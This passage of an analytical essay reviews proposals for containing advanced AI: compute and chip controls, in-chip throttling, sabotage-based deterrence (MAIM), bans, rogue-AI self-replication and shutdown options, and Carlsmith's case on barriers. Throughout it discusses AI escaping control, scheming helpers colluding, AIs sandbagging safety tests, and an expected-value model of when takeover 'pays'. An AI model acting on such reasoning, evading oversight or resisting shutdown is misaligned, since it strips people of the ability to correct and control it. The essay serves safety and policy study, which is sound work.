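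Stix and colleagues predict that pressures like these will eventually bring society to a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI has enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. People could create this state by granting the access, or an AI could create it by getting around its restrictions. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the AI's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction.

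They conclude that most paths from this state lead to a loss of control sooner or later. Even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could show in advance that a system would never malfunction, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". They still think several layers of testing, monitoring and control might hold off the disaster indefinitely.

The first half of the argument is stronger than the second. Companies and armies are clearly giving AI more access and have plain incentives to continue. But a risk that never reaches zero doesn't have to end in disaster. If the yearly risk stayed at 1 percent, the chance of at least one disaster in a century would be about 63 percent. If it started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every year, the chance of ever having one would stay below 10 percent. A lot therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than AI systems become more capable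 and more widely used.

Loss of control is also a broader idea than takeover. Stix and colleagues found 12 scenarios in the literature, and in eight of them people could eventually contain the damage, though perhaps only after enormous losses. A malfunction could black out a continent or start a war, but it is much less likely to produce the long series of well-chosen steps that an AI would need to gain decisive physical power and hold it against people who resist. Misalignment is a more important trigger for takeover than malfunction, and solving it would remove much more of the takeover risk than the powder-keg comparison suggests.

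### Can people keep the restrictions in place?

Defenders of access restriction can reply that narrow permissions often reduce an AI's usefulness less than companies fear. The email assistant is almost as useful if it archives messages instead of deleting them. A grid company might get most of its savings from good recommendations and small battery adjustments, without connecting the AI to a breaker. This argument is persuasive as long as people can keep up with the AI. If the best plan for the grid changed every few seconds, waiting for an engineer would waste much of the plan's value, and the company would want to stop waiting.

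The law can also require a person to approve certain actions, so that no manager can remove that step to save money. Mandatory approval works best when it is rare. An engineer with 400 approvals to give in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly everything. With four, the engineer has two hours for each and can call a colleague. It therefore makes sense to reserve mandatory approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as arming a weapon, changing the protection settings on a grid or giving a laboratory's robots a new organism. A superintelligence might still deceive the approver, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, but it would have to do so for each action.

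Rules that bind every competitor deal with the objection most directly. Banks spend a great deal on checking customers' identities, but no bank loses business by doing so if all its rivals must do the same. A national regulator could impose similar rules on grid companies or DNA suppliers. The RAND panel's low opinion of mandatory standards suggests that American AI developers may not face such rules soon, but a country can regulate its power grid without passing a general law on AI.

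Armies are the hardest case because no regulator has authority over them. An agreement between governments would need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI's permission to control them is a software setting that an army could change as soon as the inspectors left. The governments would therefore have to agree on something physical to inspect, such as a lock that takes two people to open, the absence of a cable between the AI and the weapons, or the chips that run the AI.

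## Can its computing power be limited or cut off?

Chips are easier to inspect than software permissions, because an inspector can count them and an army can't change the number overnight. An AI also can't run without chips, so governments could limit how much computing power anyone can use to build a superintelligence, or switch off the machines running it. Switching them off is much harder once copies of the AI have spread.

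### Few makers and very large buildings

A few companies make the best AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, using ASML's lithography machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

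The largest data centres are also very hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, they use as much power as small cities, and companies can build one on empty land in under two years. Epoch finds them through satellite images and public permits. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says the images are a useful independent check because other listings of data centres vary in accuracy. But the images don't show what the chips inside are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* also put 13 large American sites at only about 15 percent of all the AI compute delivered worldwide, so most of it was elsewhere.

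### What a halt would require

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures that governments could use to stop or restrict AI development, and rate how ready each one is. A high rating means that no technical hurdle remains, a medium rating means that real-world use would take significant effort, and a low rating means that nobody has even a working prototype. Fifteen measures rate high, twelve medium and eight low. The ratings are about technology only, so a measure can rate high even if no government has ever tried it. These are the measures that bear most directly on compute:

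| Measure | What it does | Readiness in 2025 | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales | Records who has each chip | High | Smuggling, resale and poor records of older sales |
| Location checks built into chips | Let a chip prove roughly where it is | Low | Chips made without them |
| Inspecting data centres | Confirms how many chips each one has | High | Sites that nobody declared |
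| Controlling chip-making equipment | Keeps new advanced factories from opening | Medium | A country that learns to make its own equipment |
| Shutting down chip factories | Stops the supply of new chips | High | Chips that already exist |
| Limits on training compute | Forbid training runs above a set size | High | More efficient algorithms |
| Limits enforced at data centres | Switch chips off, or restrict the links between them | High | Small or hidden sites |
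| Chips that can only run models | Make training inefficient | Medium | AI that somebody has already trained |
| Limits on home computers | Restrict sales, and perhaps monitor use | Low | The enormous number already in private hands |
| Security for model files | Stops thieves from copying a finished AI | Medium | Insiders, foreign spies and open release |
| Bans on some algorithm research | Slow the fall in how much compute an AI needs | Medium | Research that leaves little physical trace |

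Governments could back these up with spying, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports on what new models can do, all of which rate high. They could even track where leading researchers are. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledge that all this would greatly expand government power over AI development, but argue that controlling a dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures, if it were possible at all.

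Barnett and colleagues' simplest plan is to stop making new AI chips, which they think might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips. Only a few dozen factories are advanced enough to matter, and rival states could check that they were idle by watching them from space and monitoring their electricity use. But production has to stop before the world has enough chips to build a dangerous AI. Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts in 2025 that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If those forecasts are roughly right, the plan has already lost much of its value.

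### Smuggling, better algorithms and copies

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. Smugglers have evaded these limits on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even the high figure is a small share of the world's chips, so smuggling probably doesn't let a country match its rival's compute. Still, it shows that a significant number of chips can end up in places that sales records don't show.

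Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in four years, or 64 times fewer. A government that wanted to keep the same AI out of reach would have to halve its limit every eight months, until the limit applied to universities and ordinary businesses. This is why Barnett and colleagues include bans on some research. AI may also be speeding up the search for better algorithms, in which case the compute needed would fall faster than this.

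Running a finished AI takes far less compute than creating it. A common estimate is that training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, it learns from. Writing one token takes about 2*N*. The compute that trained the model could therefore write

6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

If a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same data centre could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about five million a second. That would be enough to run around 100,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating tokens than when training a model, but it would still be very large.

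A single copy needs little computing hardware. A model that takes up a terabyte would fit in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100s, which are standard data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Epoch put the world's stock at roughly 15 million H100s or their equivalent. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, the missing 15,000 chips could hold more than 1,100 copies. Limits on compute are therefore much better at preventing somebody from creating a superintelligence than at stopping one that has escaped.

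### Slowing a chip from the inside

If the operators of a data centre suspect that an AI is misbehaving but aren't sure, they may hesitate to switch everything off, because that would also stop their other customers' work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes controls inside the chip that can slow AI work by a chosen amount.

An AI chip constantly needs numbers from memory, and it keeps the ones it will soon need in a small, fast store called a cache. The controls can shrink this cache, delay its responses, limit how much data it sends at once, or restrict access to an even smaller memory next to the processors. The effect depends on what the AI is doing. Cutting one dimension of the cache to an eighth reduced a language model's speed at reading a prompt by 80 percent but hardly changed its writing speed. Making the cache eight times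 slower to respond cut writing speed by 80 percent and barely affected reading. An operator who wanted to slow an AI down reliably would need at least two of these controls.

Nobody has built a chip with these controls. Ma and Forzani tested them in a simulation of the Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. The extra circuitry would be tiny, because chips already contain similar parts, and performance would settle at the new level within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Checking that the command was authorized would probably take longer. No software on the computer could reach the controls, so even an AI that had taken over the operating system couldn't turn them off.

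That last property is the design's main advantage, but it holds only if nobody alters the chip or steals the key that authorizes the command. The design also relies on someone else to notice that the AI is misbehaving. It doesn't cover the millions of chips that companies have already installed, which an escaped AI would have good reason to prefer.

If an AI's chips are slowed by 80 percent, a plan that would have taken two days of thinking takes ten, and people can use the extra eight to investigate. With five times as many chips, the AI could do as much total work as before, although each copy would still think slowly. Buyers might object to the limit because whoever holds the key that controls the chips' speed could slow down a foreign customer's data centre during a trade dispute. A rogue AI that got hold of the key could also use it against the computers that were defending people.

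### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments could also threaten one another's data centres. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it would endanger everybody, so rivals would have good reason to stop it either way. They could start by spying, then corrupt the state's training runs by cyberattack, and finally bomb its data centres or power stations. If every state knew that its rivals could and would do this, none would dare to race for superintelligence.

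Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to make the threats predictable. States would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, begin with mild sabotage, and gradually add inspections. The plan relies on AI projects being easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of chips is fragile.

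Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, were among the first to object, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argue that giving up an AI project leaves a country about as badly off as having it destroyed, so a country under threat might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Mazarr restates their other objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and each would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start one.

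Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It forces the rival to spend money on protection instead of research, and may steer it towards less dangerous methods. They also say that much of the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Both points seem fair, but a policy of threatening attacks could still make a tense situation worse.

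In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object that AI development lacks the clear trigger that nuclear deterrence has. Everyone can recognise a missile launch, but a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also concludes that the proposal doesn't yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

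Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the trigger be a large fleet of AIs designing their own successors without human help. They expect this stage to last months or years, long enough for rivals to react. They also argue that a vague trigger can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

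Their trigger is better than a vague one such as "human-level AI", but it may be hard to see from outside. AI already does a large and growing share of AI research, and a foreign spy would have to judge when the remaining human contribution had become too small to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation when it is about acting first. That is a good answer to the worry about identifying an attacker, but it makes the visibility problem worse, because a state that strikes first has to know what its rival is about to do rather than only what has already happened.

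Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, 60 percent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

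0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Lowering each estimate by ten points would give a result of 15 percent, and raising each by ten points would give 39 percent. So even a fairly sympathetic critic thinks MAIM will probably not delay AI by six months, though a one-in-four chance is high enough for governments to plan for such a delay.

MAIM also conflicts with containment. It works best if data centres remain vulnerable, and Delaney notes that supporters might want companies to avoid the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could spy on them and intervene. But security weak enough for China to enter a network or steal a model file may also let an AI escape or criminals steal the file. A state could instead leave only the power supply exposed, by building data centres in remote places where an attack would kill few people.

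RAND researchers have proposed the opposite approach. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could seize control. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to make their societies resilient enough that neither fears a surprise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes discouraging conflict through resilience. This approach should be safer than MAIM if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects. If it isn't, promises not to interfere would protect even the most reckless project until it was too late to stop it.

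### Could governments ban superintelligence?

A ban would try to stop superintelligence from being built. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a 20-year treaty against superintelligence, with licences for large training runs and a prohibition on AI that improves itself. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes using controls in the chips to prevent AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and making developers more liable for AI that combines these qualities. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped found, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

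The statement has no legal force, and neither the United States nor China has banned superintelligence. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks and gives their developers extra duties, but doesn't forbid building more capable ones.

A ban would also need to define what it prohibits in terms inspectors could check. They can estimate how much compute a training run uses, but this only roughly predicts the AI's abilities, and better algorithms make the prediction rougher every year. A ban based on abilities would target the danger more directly, but nobody can test an AI's abilities until it exists.

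### Can an AI support itself on outside computers?

If these measures failed and an AI got out, it would need somewhere to run. Renting 13 chips at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each would cost about $285,000 a year. An AI might get that much by doing skilled work online or stealing, and one that got twice as much could pay for a second copy. If the number of copies doubled every three months this way, the authorities would have to find and switch off more than half of them every three months to make the population shrink.

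Some evidence suggests that AI can carry out parts of this. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself and keep running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy model files out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Leading models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are better evidence of which steps are hard than of what AI can do now.

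To support itself on outside computers, an AI would have to handle every step, including earning money, and keep going for months while people tried to stop it. Nobody has publicly shown an AI doing this in the real world, and none of the agents that escaped in 2026 is known to have copied itself to outside computers.

How easily an AI's copies could be shut off would depend heavily on where they ran. A large model needs data-centre chips, and a cloud company can shut those off once it knows which customer is using them. Home computers are harder to find but much worse for running a large AI. A one-terabyte model would fill the memory of about 42 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, and linking them over home internet connections would make it very slow. A smaller or compressed model might fit on one machine, but it would probably be less capable. If a capable AI did spread across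 many private computers, Barnett and colleagues think that tracking it down could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

They suggest making it harder in advance for a rogue AI to spread. Cloud companies, financial services and sites that hire freelancers could check that each customer is a real person. Security teams could find and fix software flaws before an AI used them, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with a rogue AI. Identity checks look especially useful because the models that AISI tested struggled with them, but an AI could get a human to pass the check for it.

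### A cyberattack with no known attacker

People may not know at first that an AI is responsible for an attack. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, each time with different people playing the president's national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, causes disruption across the United States, and resembles attacks reported in other countries. A week later, the advisers learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world and have begun to seize factories.

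Before they knew this, the players found it very hard to choose a response, because the best one depended on who was responsible. If China was, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so they wanted a much quicker way to identify an attacker.

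A rogue AI could take advantage of this by making its attack look Chinese, which might turn the two countries best able to stop it against each other. MAIM could increase the danger, because each country would already expect the other to sabotage its data centres.

The players looked for steps that would help no matter who was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also realised they didn't know which machines the government could shut down, or how. Many belong to private companies, and some come from abroad. Several players suggested physical off switches, but others worried that putting one in every connected product would create security and civil-rights problems.

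Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread. This evidence is weakened by the scenario, which had already put the agents nearly everywhere. Each exercise also lasted only two hours, and about two thirds of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials. The finding about attribution is more convincing because it came up in all four runs and is supported by the real break-ins of 2026, in which some victims learned of an attack only when an AI company told them.

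### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do quickly and on its own if the government had correctly identified a rogue AI with copies all over the world. The options would themselves do enormous harm, so he considers only an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. If people know which buildings the AI is in, he thinks they should cut the power there instead.

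The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse towards the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, which might destroy the small components attached to it. But a metal building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may well have this kind of protection.

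The pulse also affects more than a million square kilometres but exceeds three quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them, which might give the AI time to react. Delaney mentions an argument that only a few such explosions could set American AI back by years, but that argument includes damage to the power grid, whose long wires pick up far more energy. An AI with its own protected power supply could survive damage to the grid.

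Vermeer thinks the pulse would be a reasonable option only under four assumptions:

1. It would damage enough of the equipment that the AI depends on. Nobody can be sure of this without trying it.
2. The United States has enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
3. The pulse would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
4. Other nuclear powers would not mistake it for an attack and launch their own weapons.

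He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide pulse. The third is particularly doubtful because he assumes the AI can already survive without human maintenance. It might have protected robots and backup copies, while people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

Another option is to shut down the internet so that the AI can't spread further or coordinate its copies. The operators of the large networks that carry most traffic could stop sharing the routes it needs to follow. But many of these networks are outside the United States, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them at once. Switching off the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the main servers for this system. If they shut those servers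 down, most lookups would probably fail within about a day. But people need website names much more than computers do, and an AI could store the numerical addresses.

Cutting the physical connections would be more reliable, but there are more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites. Vermeer thinks disconnecting all of them in time would be physically impossible. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. That would slow the AI's copies without removing any. People would have to hunt for the copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled with the same outage.

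Vermeer's last option is specialized AI. One kind would multiply across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but they are highly speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

He considers none of the three options reliable, even in combination. He therefore gives priority to preventing an AI from spreading, and recommends that countries agree on a response before a crisis, because many coordinated local shutdowns could do more good and less harm than one enormous one. His conclusion is well supported for the options he studied, but he deliberately left out local measures and anything that needs long negotiation. A cloud company that can identify a suspicious customer and cut off its access to chips within an hour would be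 far more useful than a nuclear explosion in space, as long as it acts while the AI is still in a few known places.

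## Would it take another superintelligence to hold one back?

A cloud company can cut off a rogue AI within an hour only if its staff realise that the AI is their customer. If it were a superintelligence, they might notice nothing odd until it was too late. Carlsmith regards this as the main reason researchers have traditionally doubted that barriers could hold a superintelligence. The objection applies to any barrier, whether around the AI itself, a laboratory or a power station.

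### The argument, step by step

Carlsmith calls a plan for gaining power superhuman if people could not have thought of it themselves, or could not recognise it as dangerous while the AI was carrying it out. People can't block a route in advance if it never occurs to them, and they can't interrupt a plan that looks harmless. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would have superhuman plans available to it.
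2. To block those plans, people would need superhuman help, either to work them out beforehand or to spot them in progress.
3. That help would have to come from other very capable AIs, which might also have bad aims.
4. AIs capable enough to stop a superintelligence might together be capable of taking over.

If all four are true, people who recruit such helpers have only replaced one dangerous AI with several.

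Carlsmith finds the claim about superhuman plans "extremely plausible". Whether it holds depends on how many moves the AI has. No superintelligence could beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game is so small that the child can learn the right reply to every move. Chess is large enough that a grandmaster often can't guess a good program's next move. The world is much larger than chess, and people don't know all its rules. So the claim is very likely true of an AI with broad access to the world, and less likely to be true of one that can only pick a molecule from a list.

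A defender can also lose because the attacker has so many options. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one hired to protect a painting in a museum and the other to steal it. The protector could have thought of any particular way to take the painting, but there are far too many to block, and most look innocent until the painting is gone.

Some barriers work against plans that nobody has foreseen, which weakens the claim that people need superhuman help. A one-time pad keeps a message secret whatever the eavesdropper tries, which is why Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND want to build on physical and mathematical limits. A large advantage can also make up for less skill. A grandmaster who always loses to a chess program should beat it if it starts without its queen. Carlsmith allows for this, since he expects people to need superhuman help unless defence has some large built-in advantage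 over attack. But encrypting a message or disconnecting a computer from the network protects only that message or computer. Nobody can protect every hospital, waterworks and bank clerk that way, so the case for superhuman help gets stronger as people try to defend more of the world.

The last step is too quick, because AIs that can help stop a takeover may not be able to carry one out. An AI that excels at finding software flaws, for example, may be bad at running an army. The helpers would also have to be motivated to join a takeover and able to coordinate. Carlsmith thinks it fairly unrealistic to expect an AI that fixes security flaws at a biology laboratory in Indonesia to be conspiring with a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers.

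Still, he calls it "an extremely dicey game" to rely on AIs that might be scheming. People would have to stop the helper AIs from colluding with the AI they were meant to restrain, and a superintelligence might find superhuman ways to collude. People could test their barriers by asking one AI to attack them, but it might deliberately hold back. Even if it tried its hardest and failed, another equally clever AI might think of something it had missed.

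### Weaker helpers

Carlsmith's main reply is that superhuman help could come from sources other than a superintelligence with its own plans, such as a large number of weaker AIs working with people, AIs that do only one kind of job, or systems that don't pursue goals at all. Human experts already combine their abilities in a similar way, so a hospital full of ordinary doctors can treat more diseases than the best doctor in the world. Even a slow and very expensive AI would be valuable if people could trust it and consult it occasionally.

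He hopes for a period in which AIs are too weak to overpower people who take precautions, but strong enough to improve people's defences enormously. Barriers are much more likely to work on these AIs, because they could come up with fewer plans that people would fail to spot. People could use the AIs' work to strengthen the barriers and, more importantly, to learn how to give the next generation good aims. That generation could then help with the one after it.

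One problem is that AIs don't improve at everything at the same rate. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened company network in a simulation, but all the models that Artificial Analysis tested on simulated robots failed to load a washing machine. An AI could therefore be too dangerous at hacking before it was good enough at alignment research to help much. Even if there were a period when AIs were helpful but not yet too dangerous, it might be very short if takeoff is fast. Companies would also have to use that period for defence, while their rivals might be using the same AIs to build something stronger.

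The chain also has to start with helpers people can trust. Carlsmith's example of an AI too weak to scheme is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Nobody can assume that the much more capable systems of 2026, which would be the most useful helpers, are also too weak to scheme.

He therefore thinks people will need a mature science of motivation control by the time they build a superintelligence. If they had no trusted help that was better than human, he would view any plan that depends on robustly restricting a superintelligence "with a lot of skepticism". So people might not need a second superintelligence to hold back the first, but they would probably need to have solved much of the alignment problem for the AIs that helped them.

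### When a leaky barrier is enough

Lower odds of success can change an AI's choice, as Carlsmith argues, and a short calculation shows how far they have to fall. Like *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, another of his essays, it treats takeover as a rational choice. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *S*, a failed one at *F* and continued cooperation at *C*. If *p* is its chance of success, trying is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average, so takeover pays only when

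*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0, and cooperation 30. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. If better locks and better-trained guards lower that chance from 50 to 20 percent, the expected value of an attempt falls to 20, so the AI cooperates even though a takeover could still succeed.

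With other values, the same barrier may do nothing:

| What the AI is like | Success | Failure | Cooperation | Takeover pays if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| Nearly satisfied already | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Gets little from cooperating | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Expects people to shut it down anyway | 100 | 0 | 0 | Zero |

An AI that wants a modest amount of something could be nearly satisfied without taking any risks. One that wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into computing hardware would get almost nothing it wants from a job in logistics, so it would find a 20 percent chance of taking over very attractive, and even a 2 percent chance.

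Shutting down an AI that behaves suspiciously is one of the main things its developers would want to do, but an AI that expects to be shut down has nothing to lose and may act at once. Developers could make cooperation more valuable by storing a copy of the AI instead of deleting it, and promising to reward it later if it had behaved well. Carlsmith likes this kind of offer but warns that researchers often deceive AIs to test them, so an AI might mistake a sincere promise for another test.

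Another option is to make failure worse for the AI. If the AI in the first row valued failure at −70 because people had threatened to punish it, takeover would be worth attempting only if the chance of success were above 59 percent. Carlsmith strongly advises against threats, because how we treat AIs may matter morally and because he thinks the worst futures are ones in which powerful agents carry out threats against one another.

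This assumes that the AI judges its chances reasonably well. An overconfident AI might attack and lose, killing many people in the process. A very accurate one would not be deterred by a barrier that looked impressive but didn't work. An AI might also wait. If it had a 20 percent chance today but expected a 60 percent chance in two years, once people had built more robots, it might cooperate until then. And a barrier that reduced a superintelligence's chance of success from 99.9 percent to 99 percent would deter almost no AI. Partial barriers therefore help most against AIs whose success is already in doubt.

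### The case that no barrier is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a superintelligence that tried to gain decisive power over the world would succeed almost every time. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AIs rather than design them, adjusting billions of numbers until the AI behaves well without understanding what they have made. They may end up with an AI that pursues goals nobody intended. Such a superintelligence would use the planet's matter and energy for its own purposes, and people would die as a result, even if it didn't hate them.

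They don't claim to know how it would win. They again compare this to chess, where anyone can predict that the best program will beat them but nobody can predict its moves. Yudkowsky expects very little access to be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a talk in which he said that merely letting an AI send emails or write tweets "gives it vast power over the world", because it would know exactly what to say to make people do what it wants. People who hold this view also think the mistake would be permanent, because the AI would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals.

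Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would get only one real attempt. Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures, such as the loss of space probes and nuclear reactors. They can practise on weaker AIs, but the first test against an AI that could kill everyone would be different from all the practice, and nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

The chess comparison is less convincing than the argument about having one attempt. Chess players start with the same pieces, but an AI on a few servers starts with no factories, army or hands. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that it could get people to provide them. Persuasion experiments don't show anything close to that power in today's models, though they can't rule it out for a superintelligence. The argument about having one attempt doesn't depend on how an AI would gain power. It applies to every barrier that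 people can't test on an actual superintelligence, which includes nearly all of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like their institute's researchers, want an international halt, with monitoring of even small clusters of advanced chips. This is one very demanding barrier they do support, because it would apply before anybody had built a superintelligence.

### Aguirre's slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI has bad aims. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the AI, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that people would have almost no chance of keeping this control over a superintelligence.

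- Control puts people in a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable, and they would lose "regardless of initial constraints".
- Even if the AI were perfectly aligned, it would think so much faster and more deeply than people that their control would be either impossible or meaningless.
- Companies and countries are racing one another and have economic reasons to delegate more, so they would not put strong controls in place.

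To illustrate the second argument, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly growing company. While the executive sleeps for what feels like eight hours, almost 17 days pass at the company. A decision that takes the executive a day holds up the staff for seven weeks. In *Import AI 435* (2025), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains that even loyal staff would develop well-meaning ways to work around the boss, and gradually take over the decisions so that the company could run at its own speed. He finds this "quite persuasive".

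Aguirre concludes that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it, so the winner of the race to build one wouldn't control it for long. If that's right, a government couldn't rely for long on a superintelligence to guard against others.

The analogy is strongest as an argument against control that requires constant decisions. A slow executive can't approve every purchase, but could arrange in advance for the bank never to lend the company more than a fixed sum. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that control can be effective without people approving every action by hand, because limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide some of it. Thinking faster doesn't let an AI use a cable that isn't there. However, the staff would keep asking the executive to get the bank's limit raised, and would have excellent reasons each time.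 Aguirre's argument about competition is therefore a stronger objection to fixed limits than his argument about speed.

He concedes that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers used formally verified systems, took extreme care and expanded the AI's abilities gradually. He thinks this would require them to reverse nearly all their current priorities.

### Hardening the world with AI's help

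Some of that verification now takes much less human work. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, working with Anthropic's partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof. For comparison, people needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4.

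These proofs are a good answer to the worry about untrustworthy helpers, because people can rely on a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. A small program checks the proof, as with an oracle that proves theorems. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann, a computer scientist, says this program is itself verified, so getting a false proof past it is virtually impossible. A scheming AI could refuse to help, but would find it very hard to cheat. A proof also holds against attackers cleverer than anyone involved in writing it.

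A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't rule out crashes on longer inputs, or a user giving away a password. If an AI chose the properties as well as proving them, it might leave out the one that mattered, so people would still have to understand what they were asking for.

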